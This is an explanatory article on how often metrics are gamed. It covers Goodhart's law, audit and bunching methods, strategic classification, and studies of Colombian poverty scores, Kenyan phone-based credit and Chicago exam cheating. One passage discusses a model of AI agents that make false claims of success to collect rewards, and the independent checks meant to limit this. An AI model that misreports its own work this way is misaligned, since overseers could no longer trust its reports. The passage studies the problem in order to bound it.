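# How often metrics are gamed, and under what conditions

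## What counts as gaming a metric, and how its frequency is measured

A metric is a number or rank used to judge a person, an organisation or a machine, such as an exam mark, a hospital waiting time, a citation count or an AI system's benchmark score. Each metric stands in for something harder to measure, such as learning, health or usefulness. People who gain from a better result sometimes improve the metric without improving what it stands in for. Researchers in economics, education and computer science usually call this gaming.

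Suppose a city pays a bus company a bonus for every month in which 90% of the buses from a depot reach the end of their route less than five minutes late. One depot is at 80%, and any of three actions would raise it to 90%. The manager could hire two more mechanics so that fewer buses break down. The manager could tell late drivers to skip their last few stops, which the contract does not forbid. Or a clerk could enter false arrival times in the log. The city cannot tell from the figure alone which of these happened.

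In this example the city is the scorer, meaning whoever sets the metric and acts on it, and the depot is the scored party. The goal, which is what the metric is meant to stand for, is a bus service that gets passengers where they are going on time. Hiring mechanics is improvement, because it raises the score by making the depot better at the goal. Skipping stops and falsifying the log are both gaming, because they raise the score by means that do not serve the goal. Fraud is gaming that relies on deception, which here is falsifying the log. Much gaming breaks no rule. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. The pupils can then earn marks with questions that get in the way of the lesson.

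Some cases are less clear. If the manager lengthens every journey time in the timetable, the buses run no faster, but passengers get a timetable they can rely on. Whether that counts as gaming depends on exactly how the city states its goal, and so does any count of how often gaming happens.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Much of the writing on this subject starts from a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each bank tended to try to control the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had picked had broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once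 pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "just some limited empirical observation". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar view. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law: "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

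Neither Campbell's law nor Goodhart's law includes an estimate of how often metrics are gamed. Campbell claimed that the more a metric is used, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He supported this with examples, from police clearance rates to Soviet production targets, but conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Goodhart's phrase "will tend to collapse" is consistent with nearly every target failing within a year, but also with most targets holding up tolerably and a few failing badly.

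The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is stronger than Goodhart's own. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. It omits the word "tend" and the idea of pressure, which can be light or heavy, so becoming a target is enough to ruin a measure. Goodhart has not adopted this wording, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still gives the law with "will tend to collapse". The stronger form also lacks mathematical support in general. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that a metric under heavy optimisation may stay useful, become useless or turn harmful, depending on how its errors are distributed.

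A further difficulty is that a metric can come apart from its goal without anybody gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for luck. A city that rewards the best depot of the month partly rewards light traffic.
- Extremal: at extreme values the metric and the goal no longer relate as they did in the ordinary range. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
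- Causal: the scorer's own intervention changes the relation. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind was strong may slow the wind.
- Adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, acts in a way that breaks the relation. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires the scored party to act on purpose, and Manheim and Garrabrant tie Campbell's law most closely to it. If the city found that its punctuality figures had stopped tracking what passengers experienced, that alone would not show that the depots had gamed them. How often metrics fail is a different quantity from how often people game them, so a study of gaming's frequency has to find evidence of the gaming itself.

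### Four ways to measure how often it happens

The most direct method is an audit. An inspector draws cases at random and checks each one against evidence that the scored party does not control. For the buses, that could be times recorded by a person with a stopwatch at the terminus. If the check is reliable, the share of cases that fail estimates the gaming rate, which is the share of a stated set of cases in which gaming occurred. Audits that follow up tip-offs do not provide such an estimate, because they select cases that are already under suspicion. Who orders the audit also matters. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it was met, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

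Anonymous surveys ask people what they or their colleagues have done. They can reveal conduct that leaves no record, such as the skipped stops, but they depend on honest answers, and when people are asked about colleagues, ten of them may report the same incident. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) lists surveys of companies among the earlier approaches to estimating hidden fraud, along with statistical models that predict misconduct from a firm's accounts.

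The third approach is to look for statistical traces of gaming in the scores. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys such work, including studies of teachers who cheat on exams and road builders who skimp on materials. One technique is to compare two records that should agree. Jonathan Zinman and Eric Zitzewitz compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with readings from government weather stations. According to Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), the resorts consistently reported more snow, and the gap widened at weekends, particularly at resorts within driving distance of a major city. This is good evidence that resorts exaggerate more when they have more to gain. But because the gap is an average, it doesn't show whether a few resorts exaggerated a lot or many exaggerated a little.

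Bunching is another trace of gaming, and it can be detected with only one set of records. When a reward depends on a cutoff, gaming tends to leave too many scores just on the rewarded side and too few just on the other. *Shame and kudos are the spur* (Kay, 1998) illustrates this with hospital queues, saying that if the patients who have waited more than a year are counted, many people will wait eleven months.

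The numbers in this version of the bus example are invented. The log holds 12,000 arrivals for the year, and a bus counts as punctual if it is less than five minutes late. An analyst fits a smooth curve to the arrivals well away from the cutoff, uses it to estimate how many should fall in each minute near the cutoff, and compares those estimates with the logged counts.

| Minutes late | Expected arrivals | Logged arrivals | Difference |
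|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 700 | 1,000 | +300 |
| 5 to 6 | 600 | 350 | −250 |
| 6 to 7 | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| 7 to 8 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

There are 300 more arrivals than expected just inside the cutoff and 300 fewer than expected just outside it. So about 300 buses, 2.5% of all arrivals, were probably five to seven minutes late but were logged as on time.

That reading assumes that the curve would have been smooth without the bonus and that the shift was gaming. The analyst can check the first assumption against the log from a year before the bonus existed. The second may be wrong, because drivers who see that they are about to miss the five-minute cutoff may waste less time at the last few stops and actually meet it, and the log would look the same. If satellite tracking confirmed 100 of the 300 doubtful arrivals, 200 would remain in doubt, or 1.7% of the total.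 The method also misses gaming unrelated to the cutoff. For example, a depot that skips stops on every run moves the whole curve towards zero without leaving a notch.

The fourth approach, natural experiments, uses a change in rules or scrutiny that the scored parties did not choose. Zitzewitz found that compliance with a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation fell after an opponent of the rule replaced a chairman who had favoured it. Dyck and colleagues used a larger shock, the fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had Andersen as their auditor, and all of them had to find a new one while journalists and short-sellers watched for the next scandal. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could expose them but came too late to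 deter them.

Suppose that fraud comes to light at 3% of companies with other auditors and at 9% of former Andersen clients. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of fraud. It may catch less, because even the intense scrutiny of former Andersen clients will have missed some. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest from the start, the method would underestimate the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches and overestimate how much stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no such difference between the groups, and they compared the two groups again for 1998 to 2000.

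### From cases found to cases that occurred

Most published figures are detected rates: the share of cases in which someone found gaming. A detected rate is normally a lower bound on the gaming rate, and the correction is a single division:

gaming rate = detected rate ÷ share of gaming cases that someone catches

Dyck and colleagues write the rate of fraud as Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F), where F means that a firm commits fraud. Suppose a bus company has 50 depots, or 600 depot-months in a year, and inspectors find falsified logs in 18 of those depot-months. The detected rate is 3%. If inspectors catch one case in three, the true number is about 54 and the gaming rate is 9%. If they catch one in two, the rate is 6%, and if they catch one in ten, it is 30%.

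The count of detected cases is usually reliable, so most of the uncertainty comes from the catch rate, the estimated share of cases that are detected. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From this they infer that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), also used the collapse of Andersen but put the catch rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

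The definition of an offence changes the result even more. When Dyck and colleagues count accounting violations, excluding clerical errors, instead of securities fraud, the share of companies with an offence rises from 10% to 41%. Even the 10% figure covers alleged fraud, because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent. A detected rate is a lower bound on the true rate only to the extent that the detected cases are genuine.

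The measured frequency also depends on the denominator. The 18 falsified depot-months are 3% of all depot-months. If they are spread over nine depots, 18% of depots falsified a log at least once during the year. If only 60 depot-months were close enough to the 90% line for a few false entries to matter, the rate among those is 30%. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the bus company's rate of cheating, so 3% in one city and 18% in another might reflect the same amount of falsification.

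The correction for undetected cases also can't be carried over from one denominator to another. If the catch rate is right, the 3% of depot-months can be tripled to 9%, but the 18% of depots can't be tripled to 54%, because nobody knows which depots the 36 undetected depot-months belong to. The true share of depots could be anywhere from 18%, if all 36 belong to the nine depots already caught, to 90%, if each belongs to a different depot that hasn't been caught.

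### The metrics nobody writes about

Corrections of this sort don't address bias in which metrics get studied. Researchers look for gaming where they suspect it, and a study that finds falsified logs is easier to publish than one that finds accurate logs. Zitzewitz's survey covers fields where somebody had already uncovered gaming. Averaging the rates from documented cases would therefore very probably overstate the rate for metrics in general.

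Few accounts describe metrics that held up. In one, Campbell wrote that people in Chicago trusted the census but distrusted the voting figures, even though officials guarded the vote far more carefully. He attributed this to the jobs, money and power that had always depended on votes but seldom on the census. Goodhart's observation about money also had a comparison group, which most case studies lack. By 1975, relations between money and incomes had broken down for many measures of the money supply, including some that no central bank had targeted, so the targets might explain only the additional breakdown in the chosen measures.

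## Models of when gaming pays, with tests in Colombia and Kenya

Campbell's explanation for Chicago's trustworthy census was that few people had much to gain from corrupting it. Economists express the same idea as a condition. Gaming pays when

gain > cost + chance of detection × penalty

The gain is what the higher score is worth to the scored party. The cost is the time, money and effort that gaming takes, plus any guilt about it. The penalty is everything the scored party loses if the scorer finds out, including the reward.

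Suppose the bus depot earns a £10,000 bonus for a month at 90% punctuality, and falsifying the log costs £500 in a clerk's overtime. If the city finds out, the depot forfeits the bonus and pays a £30,000 fine, for a total penalty of £40,000. If the city catches one false log in five, the expected penalty is £8,000, and the depot gains £1,500 on average by falsifying the log. If it catches one in four, the depot loses £500 on average.

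The contract allows skipping stops, however, so the penalty is zero no matter how often the city notices. The depot profits unless complaints from passengers cost it more than £10,000. This is one reason to expect more gaming within the rules than fraud.

The manager can also compare gaming with improvement. If two mechanics would bring the depot up to 90% for £7,000 a month, hiring them leaves £3,000, more than the £1,500 from a false log. So the city could reduce falsification by making repairs cheaper, without adding inspectors.

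The gaming rate is the share of depots for which the inequality holds, so the condition alone does not determine it. A depot that already runs at 92% has nothing to gain from gaming, and one at 60% would have to invent so many arrivals that somebody would probably notice. The temptation is greatest for depots just below the threshold, and their number depends on where the city set it.

### More than one check

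A scorer can raise the chance of detection by adding checks. If each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, the claim escapes all of them with probability (1 − s)^K. If s is 20%, one check catches 20% of false logs, two catch 36% and three catch 49%. A second check would raise the depot's expected penalty from £8,000 to £14,400, so falsification would no longer pay.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) uses this to bound gaming by AI agents that work for one person over a long period and report on their own success. Su concludes that the gaming rate cannot exceed (1 − s)^K if the checks are independent, an agent loses at least as much from a detected false claim as it stood to gain, and an undetected false claim brings the same reward as a true one. The model also treats s as fixed, so agents do not learn what the checks tend to miss.

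Even if all of that holds, the argument limits only the share of all submitted claims that are both false and undetected, whereas Su applies the bound to the share of claimed successes that are false. Suppose that agents submit 100 claims, that 90 of them are false, and that three checks each catch half of the false ones. About 11 false claims survive alongside 10 true ones, so more than half of the claims that the scorer accepts are false, although the bound, (1 − s)^K, is only 12.5%. Agents might well submit that many false claims if detection merely cancels the gain from lying, because a false claim then leaves them no worse off on average.

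The assumption that fails most often is probably that the checks are independent. Two inspectors who both read the clerk's log amount to one check, because both would miss a good forgery. Someone with a stopwatch at the terminus would be an independent second check. In Su's simulations, a package of checks, rewards and continued employment cut the gaming rate from 33% to about 12%. But the simulated agents follow the model by construction, so the result is weak evidence of how real agents would behave.

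### When the scorer sees only part of the work

Checks, however many, do not prevent distortions that involve no false claim. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives the standard account of this problem. In their multitask model, an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The test covers basic skills but does not measure curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write well.

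On a fixed salary, the teacher has no financial reason to favour one kind of lesson over another and may teach as the school asks. Once test results bring a bonus, each hour the teacher moves from discussion to drill raises their pay. Nobody cheats, so an audit of the answer sheets would find nothing wrong, and the pupils do get better at what the test covers. But if the goal is everything a child learns, the teacher may be raising the score while doing worse at the goal.

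Holmström and Milgrom worked out how large the bonus should be. When the employer can measure task 1 and cannot measure task 2 at all, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the employee takes away from task 2 for each extra unit spent on task 1. The denominator accounts for luck. A noisy measure (large σ²) exposes the employee to risk, and an employee who dislikes risk (large r) wants extra pay for bearing it, so the best bonus is smaller.

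The numerator contains the multitask result. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 10 to the school and an extra hour on untested skills is worth 8. If each additional tested hour displaces half an untested hour, the numerator is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces a full hour, the numerator falls to 10 − 8 = 2. If untested skills are also worth 12 instead of 8, the numerator falls to −2, and the school does best to pay no bonus. This holds even when the test measures basic skills perfectly and σ² is zero.

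The argument assumes that teachers put some effort into untested skills without being paid for it. If they would do nothing on a flat salary, there is little effort for a bonus to displace. Strong rewards are also safer when C₁₂ is negative, because effort on the measured task then makes effort on the other easier.

### Strategic classification

In the multitask model the scorer chooses how much to pay for a score. Often the scorer instead decides whom to accept, and the people affected know the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their data. Contestant sees the rule and may then change the data at a cost. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct classification of the original data, while Contestant wants to be accepted at the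 lowest cost.

Contestant's best reply is to change nothing if the rule already accepts them. Otherwise, they find the change that would secure acceptance with the least money or effort, and make it if acceptance is worth more to them than what the change requires. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools used it to select students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

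Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, approval is worth 30 to an applicant, and each extra point costs the applicant 1. If people who would just break even go ahead, everyone with a true score from 570 to 599 raises it to 600, and those below 570 do nothing. If only applicants with a true score of 600 or more repay, the lender approves everyone who raised their score, and they all default.

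Because the lender moves first, it can plan for this. If it raises the cutoff to 630, only people with true scores of 600 or more find it worthwhile to reach it, and the lender again approves exactly those who will repay. But applicants with true scores between 600 and 629 now have to raise their scores to get an approval they deserved anyway.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it. The table gives the burden for 150 applicants, one at each score from 550 to 699. Of these applicants, 100 would repay.

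| Bar | Bad borrowers approved | Good borrowers who must pay | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 615 | 15 | 15 | 1.20 |
| 630 | 0 | 30 | 4.65 |

In all three rows, 30 applicants spend a total of 465 on raising their scores. A higher bar doesn't reduce that waste but shifts it from bad borrowers to good ones. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of the trade-off, assuming that a change costs more the further it raises a person's apparent chance of a good outcome. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule a lender would sensibly consider. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between these two. In the table, a bar of 615 removes half of the lender's errors while imposing about a quarter of the maximum burden.

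The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose that some applicants have to pay 2 per point because they have less spare money or worse advice. At a bar of 630, their burden is 9.30, twice that of the others. Those among them with true scores from 600 to 614 will give up, since reaching the bar costs more than the loan is worth to them. The gap between the two groups' burdens is 4.65, up from 1.20 at a bar of 615. Milli and colleagues prove that such gaps widen as the institution makes its rule more robust.

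A lender that does not plan ahead may just react to defaults. With the bar at 600, it sees that 30 of the 31 people at exactly 600 default, so it moves the bar to 601. There, 29 default, and it moves the bar again. At 615, the group on the line contains 16 good borrowers and 15 bad ones. Rejecting them all would now look like a mistake, so the lender stops, although a bar of 630 would have removed every error. In performative prediction, the general study of predictions that alter the outcomes they forecast, 615 is called a stable rule because it best fits the data it produces, even though it is not the most accurate rule.

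Finding the most accurate rule is easy here because there is only one number to change. Hardt and colleagues show that it remains feasible when the cost of a change splits into a part that depends on the starting point and a part that depends on the end point, as the price of extra books does. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small adjustment would improve them.

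Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They had to guess how hard each change would be for a spammer to make. Even with quite inaccurate guesses and only a little gaming, the method classified reviews better than a standard algorithm. Here too, they simulated the spammers' responses, so the result doesn't show that real spammers behave as the model assumes.

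### Rules that reward improvement

By assumption, the lender's applicants cannot become better borrowers, so every point they add to their scores is gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) let people choose between kinds of effort, some of which the scorer wants to encourage.

Suppose a course grade combines an exam and homework. An hour of study adds 3 points to the exam and 2 to the homework. An hour spent on hidden notes adds 4 to the exam only, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework only. Students prepare hidden notes if the exam makes up the whole grade, and copy if homework does. But when the exam counts for between 40% and 67% of the grade, an hour of study raises the grade most, because only study raises both marks. The teacher can therefore get students to study by combining two metrics that they would game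 if either were used alone.

If hidden notes become twice as effective, adding 8 points an hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes on notes and 36 minutes of copying, and gain 3.2 points on the exam and 2.4 on the homework. Both marks are higher than study would have produced, so no choice of weights will make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, a scorer cannot induce the desired effort if people can convert it into some other effort that improves their measured results. Where no such substitution exists, a weighted sum is enough, and more elaborate grading rules add nothing.

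In the hopeless case, a teacher can change what the exam measures or make hidden notes harder to use, but adjusting the weights won't help.

Students in this model know exactly how the teacher computes the grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who do not fully understand the rule or are mistaken about which actions affect which results. This is closer to most real cases, because a rule may be secret or too complicated to follow, and people may misjudge even a rule they have read.

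### Why real responses are less sharp

If applicants behaved as the model assumes, the lender's records would show 31 people at 600 and nobody between 570 and 599. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that perfectly informed, perfectly rational people produce such jumps, which real data often don't contain. The jumps arise because people in the model make the full change if it is even barely worthwhile and otherwise do nothing. Real applicants may be unsure where the bar is or how hard it is to gain a point. Some never think of trying, and a few overshoot to be safe. This turns the empty range below the bar into a shallow dip.

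A scorer who assumes that everyone games the rule can do more harm than the gaming would. Suppose that only a third of applicants respond to the rule. With the bar at 600, 10 bad borrowers get through. With the bar at 630, none do, but the lender turns away 20 good borrowers who didn't know they had to raise their scores. Raising the bar to 630, which caused no errors when everyone gamed, now causes twice as many as keeping it at 600. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the standard assumptions lead to overly strict thresholds, and they propose models in which people respond imperfectly.

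### Colombia's poverty score

Sharp jumps do sometimes appear. In the 1990s Colombia began using a census of poor households, called SISBEN, to target social spending. Interviewers asked about housing, utilities, education, income and family members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. The central government designed the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers.

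Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. They found no clear break at the cutoff score of 47 in the data up to 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and this bunching grew over the following years. The published version (2011) also reports that the jump coincided with the release of the formula.

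Several innocent explanations for the jump in scores just under 47 don't fit the evidence. The formula itself might have made those scores more likely, but the distribution across its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers is smooth at that point. If the recession of 1999 had caused the jump by making more families poor, it should also have appeared in a national household survey from 2003, and it didn't. Municipalities might have moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time, but the mix of neighbourhoods stayed about the same. None of these explanations would produce a break at exactly 47 anyway.

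Most of the recorded scores matched those recalculated from the recorded answers, so few officials had simply typed in a lower total. The false entries were mostly in the answers. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose results were suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded some 45,000 interviews in a single day, in different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31.

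The copied score of 31 does not fit the lender model, in which nobody changes a score more than necessary. This is probably because a larger change took no more effort. Once officials had found a set of answers that gave a low score, they could copy it as easily for a family at 70 as for one at 50. Checking only for bunching just below the cutoff would miss much of this gaming, because the copied scores of 31 are far from the cutoff.

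Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data. The benefits came to about 7% of the health and social security budget. If all three million were in the urban records, about one score in six was false. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on how well the household surveys represent what honest SISBEN interviews would have found.

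Officials' incentives fit the cost-benefit condition fairly closely. In Camacho and Conover's model, a mayor's party gains votes by making more families eligible but risks exposure, and votes are worth more in a close race. Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself across the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003, using interviews from the six months before each vote. When the previous mayoral race had been one standard deviation closer (about 18 percentage points of the vote), the jump at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no such relation in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier, which makes it more likely that elections were the cause.

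The evidence on detection is weaker. Municipalities with one standard deviation more community organisations or newspaper readers had jumps that were 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller. These municipalities may also differ in other ways, and the paper describes the result as suggestive.

How much the formula's release contributed is also uncertain. All municipalities received it at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Before 1998 many Colombians believed that an interview alone made them eligible, and local politicians held more interviews as elections approached. As people learned that they needed a low score, demand for low scores rose in the same years that the formula's release made scores easier to falsify.

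A second version of SISBEN began in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals still manipulated this version despite the secrecy. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, the fourth version changed the formula again and compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases. This applies the remedy of using many checks, but the databases do not provide 34 independent checks on each answer. A bank's records, for example, cannot confirm how many people live in a house.

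### Phone use in Kenya

The Colombian study had to infer gaming from old records, but in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) set up their own scoring system and paid people to game it. They studied digital credit, in which a lender's app decides whether to make a loan by analysing how the applicant uses their phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Borrowers had a motive to learn the rules, and at least one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day.

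The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly payments instead. In some weeks participants received a fixed amount, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid for one action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the final stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the user as having a high income or some other characteristic. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so a change in phone use in response to that offer is gaming.

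The weeks with a single paid action showed what each kind of gaming cost. The researchers assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change, as ½c(x − x₀)², where x₀ is normal behaviour and c depends on the action. A person who earns β for each unit will then stop at

x = x₀ + β/c

because one more unit would cost more than it brings in. The estimates of c were 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent would therefore induce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, since somebody else has to make them. People also differed. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

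Gaming makes a score less informative mostly because of these differences between people. If everyone responded to a rule by sending ten more texts, the scorer could subtract ten from every total and lose no information. But if some people send thirty more and others send none, the count partly measures how good each person is at gaming. That may occasionally be useful, if the skilled gamers are also the people the scorer is looking for.

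A standard prediction rule uses the weights that best fit normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose weights that would fit best after people had responded to them, using β/c to predict the response. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. Their robust rule lowered the weight on calls only a little, to 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents. It also replaced a small reward for incoming texts with a deduction for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

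In the final stage, the researchers assigned the two rules at random and varied how much they disclosed. Some participants learned only what the app was designed to predict, while others saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that calculated the payment for different amounts of phone use (online appendix, 2026). The table gives the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics the app was designed to predict.

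| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Switching to the robust rule when disclosing the formula would limit the increase to 9.3%. With disclosure, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in fifty. For income alone, the advantage was 5%, which could easily be chance because each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

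Knowing the rule also affected the direction in which people changed their behaviour. Among participants who had not seen the formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes went the way the rule rewarded. People who wanted to look rich had to guess how, and often guessed wrong. Among those who had seen it, 75.4% of the estimated changes went the rewarded way, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

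The model was much better at ranking the rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. People exploited the easy opportunities less than the estimated costs implied, the kind of imperfect response that Jagadeesan and colleagues had in mind. The robust rule still had the smaller error because it did not rely on people to leave those opportunities alone.

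Retraining the rule after each round of gaming was less dependable. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

These effects may be larger or smaller in real lending. Rewards were at most about $10 a week, and a larger loan would justify more effort. But the researchers also made gaming unusually easy. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), they held focus groups to find the best ways of manipulating each behaviour, and discussed such methods with every participant at the start. Participants also had no reason to fear detection, since the researchers had invited them to change their behaviour, so the experiment measured how hard gaming was when there was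 no penalty for it.

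## School exams in Chicago and New York

Unlike the participants in Kenya, teachers who change their pupils' answers hide it, so researchers have had to work out how common this cheating is from the answers themselves.

Every May, Chicago's public schools gave pupils in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam with one section in reading and three in maths. Schools received the test papers a week or two early. After the exam, staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones before sending the answer sheets to the district's central office, which gave anyone who wanted to change answers the time to do it and a legitimate reason to be marking the sheets.

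In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt analysed pupils' answers to each exam question in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years. They use "teacher cheating" to mean cheating by any member of staff.

### How to spot altered answers

Altering answers raises a class's score without teaching anyone anything, so the gain should vanish when the same pupils sit the next year's test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same for those pupils' gain a year later and combined the two:

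SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

An ordinary class, at 0.5 in both years, gets 0.5. A class at 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, as might happen with a gifted teacher, gets 1.15. One at 0.95 and then 0.10 gets 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

Scores can also jump and fall back by luck, so Jacob and Levitt looked separately at the pattern of answers. They estimated how likely each pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question, given the pupil's background and other test results. Then they ranked the classes on four signs of tampering:

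- an unlikely block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- answers that were unusually alike across the whole test
- answers that were far more alike on some questions than on others
- pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right

A working-paper version of *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes one class in which more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average score rose by 1.7 years' worth of learning, compared with 0.9 for all classes, and fell the year after.

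Among most classes, odd answers and unstable scores were only weakly related. The share of classes whose scores jumped and then fell rose sharply only among those with the oddest answers, and Jacob and Levitt took this excess as their estimate of cheating. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 classes are in the top 5% for odd answers and 50 are in the top 5% for a jump and fall in scores. By chance, two or three would be on both lists. If 13 are, about ten of them probably cheated, though nobody can tell which ten. Jacob and Levitt's calculation also allows for a slight correlation between the two measures among classes with unremarkable answers.

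On any one of the four tests, between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes had cheated, depending on how extreme a class's results had to be to count as cheating. Between 3.4% and 5.6% had cheated on at least one test in a given year, which Jacob and Levitt summarise as at least 4 to 5%.

Jacob and Levitt call their estimate a minimum because their method missed many of the cases they created by altering answers themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught just over half, or about a third if they scattered the changes. It flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who produced the same gain honestly. Jacob and Levitt also left out a practice that seemed common, in which nearly every pupil in a class ended the test with the same run of guesses, such as a string of Bs. Teachers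 had apparently filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so, which could only raise scores because wrong answers carried no penalty.

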